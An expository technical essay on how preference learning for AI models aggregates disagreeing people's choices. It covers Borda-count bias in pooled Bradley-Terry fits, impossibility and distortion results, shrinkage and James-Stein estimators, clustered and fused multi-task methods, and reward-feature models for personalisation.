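More data removes random error from a pooled fit, but the result still depends on how the fit combines the preferences of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a fit to ratings converges to each option's average score. A fit to comparisons averages people's choices instead, which can favour a different option.

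### One pair of options

Let $\Delta_j$ be person $j$'s score for A minus their score for B. Under the Bradley-Terry model this person picks A with probability $\sigma(\Delta_j)$, so the share of all answers that favour A is $p$, the average of $\sigma(\Delta_j)$ over people. The pooled learner has only one gap, $\Delta$, to fit to all these answers. With unlimited data its loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

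whose derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. The loss is therefore smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which means that the fitted model reproduces the average choice probability exactly.

Suppose 60% of people favour A by 2 points and 40% favour B by 4. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so

$$p = 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 \approx 0.54.$$

The pooled learner scores A 0.14 points above B, but the average gap across people is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$, which favours B.

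The two averages differ because the logistic curve flattens. Increasing a person's gap from 0 to 2 points raises their chance of picking the favoured option by 38 percentage points, while increasing it from 2 to 4 adds only 10. The 40% feel twice as strongly as the others, but their choices are only slightly more lopsided. If they favoured B by 40 points instead of 4, the pooled probability of choosing A would still be 0.53, even though the average score would favour B by 14.8 points.

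The pooled fit doesn't always follow the majority either. If the 60% favoured A by only 1 point, the overall probability of choosing A would fall to 0.45 and the pooled learner would rank B first. If the other group still favours B by 4 points, the pooled learner ranks A first once the majority's preference for A exceeds about 1.5 points, whereas the average score doesn't favour A until that preference exceeds 2.7 points.

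### Many options and the Borda count

With more than two options, the result also depends on which ones people compare. The Borda count of an option is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If option $z$ makes up a share $D(z)$ of the options drawn for comparison, then

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z),$$

where an option compared with itself counts as a tie, or one half. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled preference learning ranks options by this count, provided that the model is flexible enough to give every option its own score.

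Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each option's score must be zero, which requires

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count always has a higher score. Ernst Zermelo derived this identity in a 1929 paper on tournament results, though he assumed that a single set of scores explained all the outcomes.

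The appendix to Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper gives an example of how pooling can fail. The table shows the scores that three groups assign to three options.

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average score | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Everyone always picks the option they score higher. A then beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. If all three options come up equally often, the Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C. The pooled learner therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B and A's average score is more than twice as high. B ranks first only because it beats C by a wider margin than A does.

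Changing how often C comes up can reverse this. If C makes up a share $w$ of the sampled options, and A and B split the rest equally, A's Borda count exceeds B's by $0.1 - 0.4w$. The pooled learner ranks A first when $w$ is below 25% and B first when it is above, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which a much smaller change, raising one option's share of the sampling from 2% to 4%, reverses the order of the other two. The paper also estimates scores for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the sampling shares could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the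 sampling from some options to others was enough. These rankings come from a model of the survey answers rather than from real comparisons, so the results don't measure how often a deployed system ranks options wrongly.

Language models make the problem worse because they can produce the same answer in many wordings, and each counts as a separate option. In the table, adding two paraphrases of B to the pool would put A first, because more of A's comparisons would then be against B, which it beats, and fewer of B's would be against C. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide which responses count as close.

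Developers sometimes replace individual labels with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Option A in the table would then rank first because it wins both of its contests. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average score rank options in the same order if people's deviations from each option's average score are independent and follow the same distribution for every option (with a mild condition on its shape). Disagreement alone therefore doesn't distort the ranking, but it can when some options are more divisive than others, as A is in the table.

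### Why aim for the average score

Shirali and colleagues ask what a single policy (the rule by which a system picks its responses) should aim for when it has to serve everyone. They argue that adding a constant to all of one person's scores shouldn't change which option comes first, because the zero point of each person's scores is arbitrary.

Many familiar targets fail this test. Suppose one person scores X at 3 and Y at 1, and another scores X at 0 and Y at 1. A rule that protects the worst-off person picks Y, because Y's lowest score is 1 and X's is 0. Now add 10 to both of the second person's scores. Both people still make the same choices, but the rule picks X. X's average score is half a point higher than Y's in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's scores pass the test. They choose equal weights, arguing that counting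 some people more than others needs a strong justification.

The Borda count also passes the test. It scores an option partly by the scores of other options, so it falls outside the theorem and depends on sampling. The theorem therefore supports the average only if the target should score each option independently of the others.

Treating one person's 2 points as equal to another's is a further assumption. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the gap between two options from how consistently someone chooses, so a careless person appears to have weaker preferences and has less influence on the average. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of target is a social question as well as a technical one, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

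### What anonymous comparisons cannot show

In the 60/40 example, people choose A 54% of the time, but B has the higher average score. People would also choose A 54% of the time if everyone favoured A by 0.14 points, and then A would have the higher average score. If the data don't record who gave each answer, these two populations produce identical datasets of any size, so no method can tell from the data which option has the higher average score.

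Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any number of options and any continuous curve linking scores to choices. In one proof, they multiply everyone's scores by a large number, such as 100, and add indifferent people until the original population makes up only 1% of the total. The average scores are unchanged, but at least 99% of the answers are now coin flips. As the multiplier grows, the data look the same whatever the true ranking is, so no method is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

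This proof relies on a few people having extremely strong preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead assume that every score lies between 0 and some maximum $\beta$. They measure distortion, the best achievable average score divided by the average score that a method achieves. With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

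$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The top option under the Borda count, and so under a pooled fit, has a distortion of at most the square of this number. If $\beta = 1$, even someone with the strongest preference picks their favoured option only 73% of the time, and the pooled learner's top option is guaranteed at least 85% of the best average score. If $\beta = 5$, that person picks it 99% of the time, and the guarantee falls to 16%. Pooled comparisons are a fairly safe guide to the average when nobody feels strongly. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

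Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour, and this makes the guarantee for pooled learning much weaker. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. They find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the limit. Instead of scoring responses, it looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote.

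### What linked answers add

Shirali and colleagues use answers known to come from the same person to improve direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. The standard method in effect treats the average choice probability as if it were the choice probability of someone with the average gap $\bar\Delta$. They add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(\Delta_j) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_j).$$

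As in the earlier coin example, anonymous answers are not enough to estimate this variance, but two answers from each person are, even to different questions. A second model learns from these pairs how likely the same person is to give any two answers, which gives an estimate of the variance.

The correction is only approximate. In the 60/40 example, the average gap is −0.4, and the uncorrected formula predicts that people choose A 40% of the time. The true figure is 54%. The corrected formula predicts 47% with the estimated variance, and 55% if the correction is doubled. Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation where three types of user had different favourites among 40 possible responses. The standard method favoured responses in the middle, although those on either side had higher average scores. The correction moved the policy towards the higher-scoring responses,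 and a stronger correction than the theory suggests worked better still.

How much information a designer needs depends on the assumptions. Halpern and colleagues describe models, based on known features, in which two comparisons per person can reveal the full distribution of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) instead cites a result that requires rankings of at least three responses.

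### Why a consistent direct loss discards disagreement

Suppose a designer has far more information, with one answer from every type of user on every comparison. Then there is a direct loss that leads to the right policy for the average score given unlimited data, a property Shirali and colleagues call consistency. Their loss uses only the comparisons on which all types agree.

Unanimous answers are informative because of a convenient property of the logistic curve, $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$. If the types answer independently, the odds that they all pick A rather than all pick B are

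$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

These odds depend only on the sum of the gaps, and dividing the sum by the number of types gives the average. Split votes don't have this property. For example, the odds of "type 1 picks A and type 2 picks B" against the reverse depend on $\Delta_1 - \Delta_2$, which says nothing about the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent direct loss must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. (The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to them.)

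Keeping only unanimous answers can waste nearly all the data. The 60/40 example has five equally common types, three favouring A by 2 points and two favouring B by 4. All five agree on only about one comparison in 540, so the designer would need about 2,700 individual answers to get one unanimous result. When the types do agree, they pick B 88% of the time, so the unanimous results correctly favour B.

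Shirali and colleagues tested their loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The share of test pairs that the reward model ordered in line with the average score rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. For direct training, it rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers kept drawing new answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so the results don't reflect any loss from discarding data. Asking real people repeatedly would be expensive, and they might give the same answers each time.

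As a solution, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores. The designer then relabels the comparisons with these averages and trains a single policy on them. This method uses the split votes as well as the unanimous ones and still trains the policy toward the average score, but it requires training and storing an extra model for every type.

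If each type is a single person, each model also needs enough answers from that person. Averaging the individual learners cancels much of their independent noise, so the average can be useful even when each learner is too inaccurate to serve its own user. But errors in the same direction don't cancel. For example, learners overestimate the gap between options when people happen to pick the same one every time.

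### Whether the compromise is acceptable

A system that gives everyone the same response has to compromise somewhere, however its designers train it. Shirali and colleagues note that a shared policy may be preferable when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and that it is unavoidable if the system can't tell what type of user it is serving. Pooling also takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to sort people into types.

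The Borda count can be a reasonable compromise too. Halpern and colleagues point out that it favours responses many people find acceptable over polarising ones. In the table, everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Flattening strong preferences also keeps a small group with extreme views from deciding the result, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a danger of maximising average scores.

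But the same flattening can hide serious harm to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the pooled learner scores this information lower, even though the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. In an example from the appendix of Shirali and colleagues' paper, 90% of people favour a response by half a point, while the other 10% find it offensive and score it 10.5 points lower than the alternative. The pooled learner still ranks it first, because a response can have a high Borda count even when some people strongly object to it.

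A pooled learner can also favour an option that nobody strongly prefers. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader, one strongly favouring long summaries, one strongly favouring short ones, and one slightly favouring medium-length ones. The pooled learner ranks medium-length summaries first, by 0.502 to 0.499, although long and short summaries both have higher average scores.

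Halpern and colleagues' main objection is that reward modelling settles trade-offs between values implicitly and obscures how it does so. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how this can happen. They trained a reward model on comparisons of chatbot responses, half labelled by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, with no information about which standard applied. On 187 prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, a model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the unsafe response higher 4% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52% of the time. The model trained on both did so 25% of the time, a compromise that no one had chosen.

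Their remedy is to predict a spread of scores for each response and judge it by the low end of that spread, which penalises responses that score differently under the two standards. The best version lowered the rate to 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The method doesn't require data on who gave each answer or which standard they used, but it assumes that the scores of different responses vary independently. Without some assumption like that, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine the spread.

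The implicit rule also gives annotators a reason to answer dishonestly. In the table, if the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and A would come first.

The Borda count is defensible if the goal is broad acceptability, but a ranking that depends on how often each option came up is much harder to defend. Someone who wants the average score can't assume that pooled comparisons will provide it, unless preferences are weak or the options are about equally divisive. Checking this requires at least some sets of answers known to come from the same person.

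A system that knows something about its users may not need to give them all the same compromise. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that uses known group memberships and needs only one comparison per person. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice would have scored 8% higher than their method and 28% higher than Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mix of coffees.

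## Pulling individual estimates towards the group

A system that knows whom it is serving can give each person a separate estimate and still learn from everyone's answers. The simplest way is to average the person's own mean rating $\bar x_j$ with the group mean $\bar x$:

$$\hat\theta_j = w\,\bar x_j + (1-w)\,\bar x.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it shrinks each person's distance from the group. If the designer knows the group mean exactly, the squared error averaged over people is

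$$(1-w)^2\,V + w^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The first term is what remains of the pooling bias, and the second is what remains of the noise in the person's own ratings. Their sum is smallest at

$$w = \frac{V}{V + s^2/n}.$$

In the running example, with $V = 0.04$, $s^2 = 1$ and ten answers per person, $w$ is 0.29 and the shrunken estimate's error is 0.029. The individual learner's error is 0.10, and the pooled learner's is 0.045 with 21 people. Estimating the group mean from those 21 people's ratings raises the shrunken estimate's error to 0.033, which is still lower than the other two learners' errors.

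Shrinkage has its largest advantage near the crossover of 24 answers, where its error is about half that of either simple learner. With 100 answers per person, its error is 0.008, barely below the individual learner's 0.010. The best weight on a person's own mean also equals $n/(n + s^2/V)$, so the group mean again counts as much as 25 ratings. This weight is 17% for someone who has given five ratings and 80% for someone who has given 100.

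A small step away from full pooling always helps if people differ at all. Raising $w$ slightly above zero reduces the bias term in proportion to $w$, but adds noise only in proportion to $w^2$. Agorio and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that keeps each person's estimate within a set distance of a shared centre. If the noise is normally distributed, some distance above zero gives a lower expected error than full pooling. For neural networks, they suggest limiting how far apart the models' predictions can be, rather than their weights, because networks with similar weights can behave very differently.

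### Estimating how much people differ

The best weight depends on $V$, which the designer has to estimate. People's average ratings are more spread out than their true values, because each average also contains noise. The variance of these averages is about $V + s^2/n$, or 0.14 in the example. The designer can estimate $s^2$ from the scatter within each person's ratings, then subtract $s^2/n = 0.10$ from 0.14 to get an estimate of 0.04 for $V$. This is called empirical Bayes, because it estimates the distribution of people's true values from the same data it then adjusts.

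The subtraction is unreliable with few people. If true values follow a normal distribution, the estimate of $V$ from 21 people has a standard error of about 0.044, which is larger than $V$ itself. The estimate comes out negative nearly 20% of the time, and the designer would then wrongly conclude that everyone is the same. This happens about 40% of the time with five people and less than 1% of the time with 200.

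The best-known estimator of this kind is the James-Stein estimator, which sets

$$w = 1 - \frac{(m-3)\,s^2/n}{\sum_j (\bar x_j - \bar x)^2}.$$

With normal noise of known variance and at least four people, its expected total squared error is lower than the individual learner's whatever the true values are. But Duan and Wang point out that if everyone's true value is the same, its error is three times that of the pooled mean. The table gives expected errors when each person gives ten answers and the population variance is 0.042, the value used earlier to match $V = 0.04$ among 21 people.

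| People | Individual | Pooled | James-Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| 21 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

With five people, the designer would do better to pool everything. Replacing negative weights with zero lowers the James-Stein error to about 0.065, which is still higher than the error from pooling.

Hierarchical Bayes gives the group mean and $V$ probability distributions and averages over their plausible values, so the results depend less on a single, possibly inaccurate estimate of $V$. But the designer has to choose a prior distribution for $V$, and with only a handful of people, that choice can largely determine how much the method pools.

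### Early uses on human preferences

Market researchers used hierarchical Bayes to estimate people's preferences long before anyone trained chatbots on preference data. In conjoint analysis, people rate hypothetical products, and the researcher estimates how much each person values each feature. Fitting each person's values separately by least squares requires more ratings from each person than there are features, so complex products need long questionnaires.

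Lenk and colleagues tested a way around this in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (1996). They took people's ratings of a full set of products, deleted some at random and fitted the hierarchical model to the rest. The model could still estimate each person's values after so many deletions that least squares had no unique solution, so a person no longer had to rate more products than there were features.

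Lenk and colleagues also calculated how to divide a fixed budget between people and ratings per person when everyone rates the same products. When people differ more, relative to the noise in their ratings, it is better to recruit more of them and ask each for fewer ratings. This agrees with the earlier budget formula and likewise applies when the goal is to describe the population. The calculation assumes that people answer a long questionnaire as carefully as a short one. If they don't, short questionnaires are even better.

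*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The model describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are old or how many are doctors. It gives each respondent a weight for every feature, although a session has only 13 dilemmas. These weights determine a score for each outcome, and the respondent's choice depends on the two scores as in the Bradley-Terry model.

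The model assumes that each person's 18 weights come from a normal distribution around the group's average weights. It also estimates how the weights vary together. If people who put a high value on saving infants also tend to put a high value on saving pregnant women, one answer about infants shifts the estimates of both weights, which shrinking each weight separately can't do.

Kim and colleagues trained models on each respondent's first eight answers and tested them on the other five, using samples of 4 to 128 people. They compared the hierarchical model with one that used pooled weights and one that fitted separate weights for each person. The hierarchical model kept improving as people were added, but the separate models didn't, because they estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone. Eight yes-or-no answers are far too few to determine 18 weights, so most of the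 information about each person's weights had to come from other people. This is a modest test, because the five remaining answers came from the same session as the first eight.

### Why pooling can help with unrelated problems

The James-Stein result doesn't require people to have anything in common. Gupta and Kallus (2019), in *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization*, show that pooling data can also improve many business decisions when the problems are unrelated. They simulated 10,000 separate stocking problems with 20 observations of demand each, where running short cost nine times as much per unit as overstocking. Mixing in data from the other products removed more than 80% of the avoidable cost of solving each problem alone.

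This seems to contradict the existence of pooling bias, but the method pools only as much as the data justify. Noise makes a set of estimates too spread out, whether or not the true values are related, so pulling them all slightly towards any fixed point reduces the average error. In the case of squared error, Gupta and Kallus derive the reduction from the best amount of pulling, which in the notation used here is

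$$\frac{(s^2/n)^2}{s^2/n + V},$$

where $V$ is now the average squared distance from the chosen point. This is always positive, but it can be tiny. With ten answers each, the error falls by 71% when $V = 0.04$, but by only 2.4% when $V = 4$. For truly unrelated quantities, the best policy is usually close to not pooling at all.

Their algorithm, Shrunken-SAA, finds by trial how far to pull the estimates. (SAA stands for sample average approximation, the standard method of choosing the decision that would have worked best on the observed data.) It adds $\alpha$ artificial observations to each problem, drawn from a common distribution such as the average over all problems. It then leaves out one real observation at a time, makes the decision without it, and records the loss on that observation. The algorithm keeps the $\alpha$ with the lowest total loss over all problems. In the rating example,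 the ideal $\alpha$ is again 25.

Gupta and Kallus prove that for several classes of problem, this choice approaches the best possible one as the number of problems grows, even if each has only a few observations. Their proof treats the number of observations in each problem as random. As with estimating $V$, the choice is reliable when there are many problems or people.

Shrinkage is guaranteed to reduce the average error, but it still makes the estimates worse for some people. At the best weight in the running example, anyone whose true value is more than 0.42 points from the group mean has a larger error than they would with an individual learner. If values follow a normal distribution, that is about 3% of people. The harm is worse in the earlier case, where 20 people agree perfectly and one differs by 0.94 points. Shrinkage gives that person an error of 0.42, which is about half the error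 from full pooling but four times the error from an individual learner.

Even the average gain isn't guaranteed when the goal is to predict choices. Suppose everyone picks option A more than half the time, but the designer pulls estimates towards a fixed point below one half. Pulling can then turn a correct prediction of A into a wrong prediction of B, but can never correct a wrong one. Gupta and Kallus use a case like this to prove that pooling sometimes offers no benefit. Conversely, heavy pooling works well even when $V$ is large if the same decision is best for very different people. The algorithm should therefore choose $\alpha$ by minimising the loss that the designer cares about.

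### Limiting how far anyone's estimate moves

Ordinary shrinkage moves each person's estimate in proportion to its distance from the group, so it moves unusual people's estimates furthest. Duan and Wang's method, adaptive and robust multi-task learning (ARMUL), limits this movement. It adds to each person's loss the penalty introduced earlier, $\lambda\,\lVert\theta_j - \gamma\rVert$, where $\gamma$ is the shared centre. The distance in this penalty is not squared; squaring it would give ordinary shrinkage and, with a suitable $\lambda$, the James-Stein estimator.

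For average ratings, Duan and Wang show that the solution moves each person's average towards the centre by $\lambda$, or all the way if the distance is less than $\lambda$. The unsquared penalty pulls equally hard at any distance, so an estimate stays apart from the centre only if the person's own data outweigh the pull. A squared penalty's pull weakens near the centre, so estimates get close without becoming equal. If everyone's average is close enough to the centre, all the estimates become identical and the method is exactly the pooled learner.

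The centre is also protected from extreme ratings, because each person pulls on it with a force of at most $\lambda$. In the earlier example with average ratings of 2, 3 and 7 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the centre is 3. If the third person's average were 70, the centre and the other two estimates would stay the same, and that person's estimate would be 69.5. A squared penalty that halves everyone's distance from the mean would give estimates of 13.5, 14 and 47.5, which are too far from the three people's averages to be useful.

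Duan and Wang recommend $\lambda = c\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of answers per person, and $c$ is a constant. This is roughly the size of the noise in an individual estimate, so the method merges the estimates of people whose apparent differences could easily be noise. When people give different numbers of answers, the formula uses each person's own $n$, and the estimates of those with more answers are pulled less towards the group. The designer needs to know how noisy the answers are, but not how much people differ.

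The constant $c$ matters a great deal in practice. For one parameter and a noise variance of 1, the proof uses $\lambda = 6\sqrt{2(\ln m + t)/n}$, where $t \geq 2$ sets the confidence level. With 21 people and ten answers each, $\lambda$ is about 6 points, which is 30 times the typical distance between a person and the group and would pool practically everyone. In their experiments, Duan and Wang instead chose $c$ by cross-validation, holding out a fifth of everyone's data at a time and keeping the constant that predicted it best.

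Their error bound allows for a share $\varepsilon$ of people who may differ from the rest by any amount, while everyone else lies within $\delta$ of a common centre. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average squared error is at most

$$\frac{d}{mn} + \min\Big\{\delta^2,\ \frac{d}{n}\Big\} + \frac{\varepsilon d}{n}.$$

The term $d/(mn)$ is the noise that remains after pooling everyone's answers. The middle term is the error due to ordinary differences between people, and it never exceeds the individual learner's error of $d/n$. The last term is the error due to not knowing who the outliers are. With 20 people in perfect agreement and one outlier, $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1/21$, so at ten answers each the three terms are 0.005, 0 and 0.005. Because constants are omitted, these numbers show only the relative size of the terms. The outlier's own error stays comparable to the individual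 learner's, apart from a logarithmic factor.

As in the case without outliers, no method can guarantee much better. However, the designer can't calculate the bound from the data, because any estimate of $\delta$ is too noisy. So although ARMUL can adapt to how similar people are, the designer can't tell how well it has done.

Duan and Wang tested ARMUL on recordings from 30 volunteers who wore a smartphone at the waist while walking, sitting, standing or lying down. The task was to tell sitting from the other activities, using 101 parameters and between 225 and 328 training examples per person. Individual models were wrong 1.95% of the time, the pooled model 3.48%, and ARMUL 1.12%. People's movements evidently differed too much for one model to fit everyone well, but using other people's data still reduced errors.

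### Sorting people into groups

A single centre is a poor summary if people form distinct groups. Park and colleagues propose a reward model for each of $K$ groups, partly because fine-tuning a language model for every user is impractical. Without needing group labels, the method assigns each person to the reward model that makes their answers most probable, and chooses the $K$ models to maximise these probabilities overall.

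The number of groups, like the weight in shrinkage, controls how much each person's estimate depends on other people's data. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in which adding groups lowers the bias, because the people in each group are more alike, but raises the variance. Using one group gives the pooled learner, and using as many groups as people allows a separate model for each person.

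It can take many answers from each person to assign people to the correct camp. Suppose two camps of equal size have averages 0.4 points apart, so that $V = 0.04$ again, and the designer already knows both averages. The table compares placing each person in the nearer camp with ordinary shrinkage towards the overall mean.

| Answers each | People in the wrong camp | Error from choosing a camp | Error from shrinkage |
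|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With ten answers from each person, assigning people to camps is hardly more accurate than pooling everyone, even though the camps are real. It becomes more accurate than shrinkage only at around 50 answers each. A designer with little data could instead average the two camps' values, weighting each by the probability that the person belongs to that camp, given their answers. This lowers the error at ten answers to 0.028.

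Forcing each person into one camp gives poor estimates for people in between. The estimate for someone exactly halfway has a squared error of 0.04 whichever camp they are assigned to, and more answers from them never reduce it. Their own average would be more accurate once they had given more than 25 ratings. A few answers can also move them from one camp to the other, abruptly changing how the system treats them.

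The clustered version of ARMUL reduces this problem by keeping each person's estimate near a group centre without forcing the two to be equal. Duan and Wang prove that, with high probability, it recovers the groups perfectly if the centres are at least a fixed distance apart, no group is very small, and members differ from their centre by less than the noise in an individual estimate. If members are more spread out, the proof only guarantees an error of at most roughly $K$ times the individual learner's typical error. In the smartphone data, clustered ARMUL had an error rate of 0.84%, while forcing people into groups gave 2.15%, which was worse than individual models.

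Evidence for grouping people by their preferences over text is much weaker. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) tested the idea on comparisons of Reddit summaries by 21 workers, using GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small, old language model. They split the workers into two groups according to what the model had learned about each worker. The pooled reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are close to guessing, and the paper doesn't give the pooled model's score on each group separately, so the group models may have scored higher only because the groups' comparisons were easier to predict.

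### Sharing some preferences but not others

Groups and single centres treat a person as typical or unusual in every respect. But someone might care about garbage as much as everyone else does and be unusual only in not minding trespassing. Li and Li (2026), in *Multitask Regression with Pairwise Fusion*, published in September 2026, allow for this by comparing people one feature at a time. If $\theta_{jk}$ is person $j$'s weight on feature $k$, their penalty is

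$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{d}\ \sum_{i<j} \lvert \theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk} \rvert.$$

The penalty covers every pair of people, so the method needs no centre and no preset number of groups. Like ARMUL's penalty, it is unsquared and can make estimates exactly equal, so two people can share a weight on garbage while keeping different weights on trespassing.

The error depends on the number of exceptions $r$, meaning personal weights that differ from the most common value for their feature. With noise variance $s^2$ and enough answers from each person, the total squared error over all people and features is of order

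$$\frac{s^2}{n}\Big[d + r\ln\Big(\frac{e\,d\,m}{r}\Big)\Big],$$

compared with $s^2 dm/n$ for individual learners. Suppose 21 people have weights on 12 features and only 10 of the 252 weights are exceptions. The bracket is then about 54 instead of 252. The logarithm is the cost of finding out which weights are exceptional.

Li and Li simulated 60 regression tasks, each with 40 weights and 140 observations. Each task can stand for one person. They changed a growing share of the weights at random and measured the total squared error.

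| Weights changed | Separate models | Pooled model | Pairwise fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 46.4 | 95.0 | 12.3 |
| 40% | 46.3 | 211.4 | 31.9 |
| 100% | 46.5 | 277.3 | 45.5 |

With just one weight in ten changed, pooling had twice the error of separate models, while fusion had about a quarter of their error. When no two people shared a weight exactly, fusion had almost no benefit. Real people's preferences are probably similar but not equal, and the simulation doesn't cover that case.

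Li and Li also prove that if at least half the people share all their weights, fusion gives those people identical estimates, even if nobody has identified them in advance. When there are few outsiders (people whose weights differ from the group's) and they differ on few features, each person can supply far fewer answers than there are features, as long as the total number of answers is large enough. This works even when outsiders differ only slightly from the group, though the method can then give them the group's estimates too. That does little harm to predictions for them, but it means identical estimates aren't evidence of identical preferences.

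## Shared features with personal weights

The methods so far need a list of features before they can estimate anyone's weights. For text, nobody has a complete list of what matters to people, so the learner has to find the features too. It can learn them from everyone's answers and learn each person's weights from that person's answers alone. Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. Person $j$'s score for option $y$ in context $x$ is

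$$r_j(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{jk}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

The $d$ features $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone, and $w_{jk}$ is how much person $j$ values feature $k$. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as before.

Suppose one feature measures garbage collection in an episode and a second measures care around other agents' orchards. Episode A has the values (3, 1) and episode B has (1, 2). Someone who gives both features a weight of 1 scores A at 4 and B at 3, and picks A 73% of the time. Someone who cares only about orchards, with weights of 0 and 1, scores A at 1 and B at 2, and picks A 27% of the time. The two people prefer different episodes because their weights differ, and the model pools only the features, which have the same values for both people.

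### Why a newcomer needs few answers

A common starting point is a pretrained network that turns each response into a list of numbers called an embedding. Suppose the embedding has 4,096 numbers and 1,000 people have answered questions. Separate linear models would use 4,096 weights per person, or about 4.1 million in all. If the models instead share 10 features, each a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, the features use 40,960 parameters and each person adds only 10 weights. That makes about 51,000 parameters in all, or 51 per person.

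The reduction is even larger for someone who arrives after the features have been trained, because the learner has to estimate only 10 numbers instead of 4,096. In the earlier formulas, the individual learner's error and the crossover point are both proportional to the number of parameters, so both fall by a factor of about 400 if the features capture everything that person cares about.

Park and colleagues prove a bound for newcomers that has two main parts. The part due to errors in the shared features shrinks as the training raters give more answers in total, while the part due to the newcomer's own weights shrinks only as the newcomer answers more questions. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the loss from imperfect personal weights below order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a newcomer needs few answers only if $d$ is small.

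### Joint training, then logistic regression

The first stage fits the features and all the raters' weights together. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network that computes the features, training minimises

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i} -\log \sigma\Big(w_j \cdot \big[\phi_\theta(\text{chosen}_{ij}) - \phi_\theta(\text{rejected}_{ij})\big]\Big),$$

where $i$ runs over person $j$'s answers. Every answer helps to shape the features, but each person's weights appear only in the terms for that person's answers.

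In the second stage, the designer freezes the features and fits only the newcomer's weights. The differences in brackets are now fixed numbers, so this is ordinary logistic regression with $d$ inputs, and its loss has no false minima.

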